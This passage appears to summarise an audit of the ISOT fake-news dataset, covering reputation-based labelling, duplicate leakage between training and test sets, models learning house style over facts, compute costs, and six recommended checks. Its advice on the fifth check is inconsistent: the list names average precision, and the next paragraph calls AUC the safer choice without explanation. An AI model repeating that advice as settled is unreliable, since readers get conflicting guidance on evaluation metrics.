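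Torabi Asr and Taboada (2018), in *The Data Challenge in Misinformation Detection*, trained a classifier on articles from eight sources, labelled by each source's reputation as trusted, satire, hoax or propaganda. They then tested it on 1,380 articles about the 2016 US election that BuzzFeed's checkers had rated individually. The classifier predicted "hoax" most often, whatever the rating, and it labelled mostly true articles "trusted" hardly more often than mostly false ones. Six of the nine Facebook pages that supplied these articles were partisan, yet the checkers had rated 79% of the articles mostly true.

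The classifier's labels matched the ratings better on 145 articles that the fact-checking site Snopes had covered. Torabi Asr and Taboada think this is because the Snopes articles cover many topics, including some typical of suspicious sites. Reputation labels therefore carry some information about truth, but not enough to judge most articles.

If ISOT has the same problem, its high scores are more worrying. If 30% of the articles labelled fake were accurate, a perfect fact-checker would match only 86% of the labels in the cleaned dataset, while a model that recognised house style could still match 99%. Training would then favour recognising style over checking facts.

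### What else the audit left out, and what it cost

Verma searched only for exact duplicates, so lightly edited copies may remain, and 19.37% is a lower bound. He tested only one transformer, without tuning its settings, and it is unclear whether a current language model would fail in the same way. He did not edit articles to see which cues the models follow, for example by rewriting a fake story in Reuters style without changing its claims. He also did not measure how well people can do the task from the text alone.

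What he did was cheap. The linear experiments, 20 in all, took about 12 minutes on an ordinary processor. The main DistilBERT runs took 32 minutes on a laptop's graphics chip, the repeated runs another hour, and the LIAR test less than a minute. He recommends six routine practices for anyone who uses ISOT or a similar dataset:

1. Train a classifier on the metadata alone.
2. Report the score with 1% to 2% of the training data.
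3. Report the share of test texts that also occur in training.
4. Report a split by topic or source beside the random one.
5. Where the class shares differ between tests, report F1 at matched shares and average precision.
6. Do not treat a validation score from the training sources as a sign that the model will work elsewhere.

The first check should come before any other modelling, since it would have exposed the problem with ISOT in seconds. For the fifth check, AUC is safer than average precision to report alongside matched F1.

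The list does not include checking whether the labels are correct, which requires human reviewers. A dataset builder could randomly sample 100 articles labelled fake and have fact-checkers rate each one without seeing its source. If 30 turned out to be accurate, the 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong labels in that class would be 22% to 40%.
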